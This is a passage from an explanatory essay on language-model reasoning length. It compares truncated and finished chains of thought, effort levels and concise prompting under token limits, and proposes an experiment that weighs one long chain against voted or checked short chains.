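Here a truncated chain was clearly better than none, and accuracy kept improving as the chain got longer. The content mattered too, because accuracy fell by almost 18 points when the researchers swapped in reasoning from another question. These results make it less likely that unfinished reasoning generally misleads a model, and more likely that the low scores in *Broken Chains* come from missing answers. But in the "none" row, the model had to pick a letter immediately, without writing any steps. The table doesn't include a finished short chain of the same length, and neither do the Qwen team's thinking-budget curves.

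The gpt-oss models have trained effort levels, so short and long reasoning can be compared within the same model. Carlon and colleagues let a run at low or medium effort finish, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length. Across two model sizes and two tests, the finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the cut-off runs.

This comparison favours the lower-effort setting, which determines where the cut falls. With a fixed limit of 512 tokens, lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Most of this lead came from questions on which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. When neither had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. Lower effort therefore won mainly because it reached an answer within the limit, and there was little sign that its reasoning was better token for token. High effort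 could be more accurate when it had enough tokens to finish.

Prompting can also help under a tight token limit. When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to be sure of. Giving an exact limit in the prompt had much less effect, and Qwen3-14B evidently can't fit its reasoning to one. On GPQA Diamond, its median chain had about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384.

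### The experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments holds the weights, the total tokens and the method of choosing an answer fixed at the same time. A decisive one would use a hybrid model and several hundred new problems with checkable answers, sorted by how often the model solves them in separate runs. For each problem, it would spend the same total number of tokens in four ways:

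1. One long chain, which the software closes in time for the model to answer.
2. Independent short chains, with a vote on the answer.
3. The same short chains, with a perfect checker in place of the vote.
4. Short chains in sequence, each starting from a brief summary of the last.

The token total would have to include every discarded attempt and range from about 1,000 to 100,000. At the upper end, a fifth condition should sample several long chains and take a vote on their answers, because a single chain would usually finish long before reaching the limit.

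If the long chain beats the short chains even when a perfect checker picks from their answers, repeated short attempts can't replace it at that token limit. If the long chain loses to the perfect checker but beats the vote, the short mode is already finding the right answers, and the long mode's advantage is in choosing them. If the vote wins, the extra length is wasted on problems of that difficulty. The fourth condition tests whether a model needs the full text of a long chain or only the results it has reached so far.

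Thinking leakage could spoil the comparison, so the researchers would have to measure how much long reasoning the "short" chains contain. A model trained to write 30,000 tokens is also at a disadvantage when limited to 2,000. The fairest comparison would train two copies of the same base model with the same amount of computing, rewarding one for a single long answer within the limit and the other for the result of a vote over short ones.
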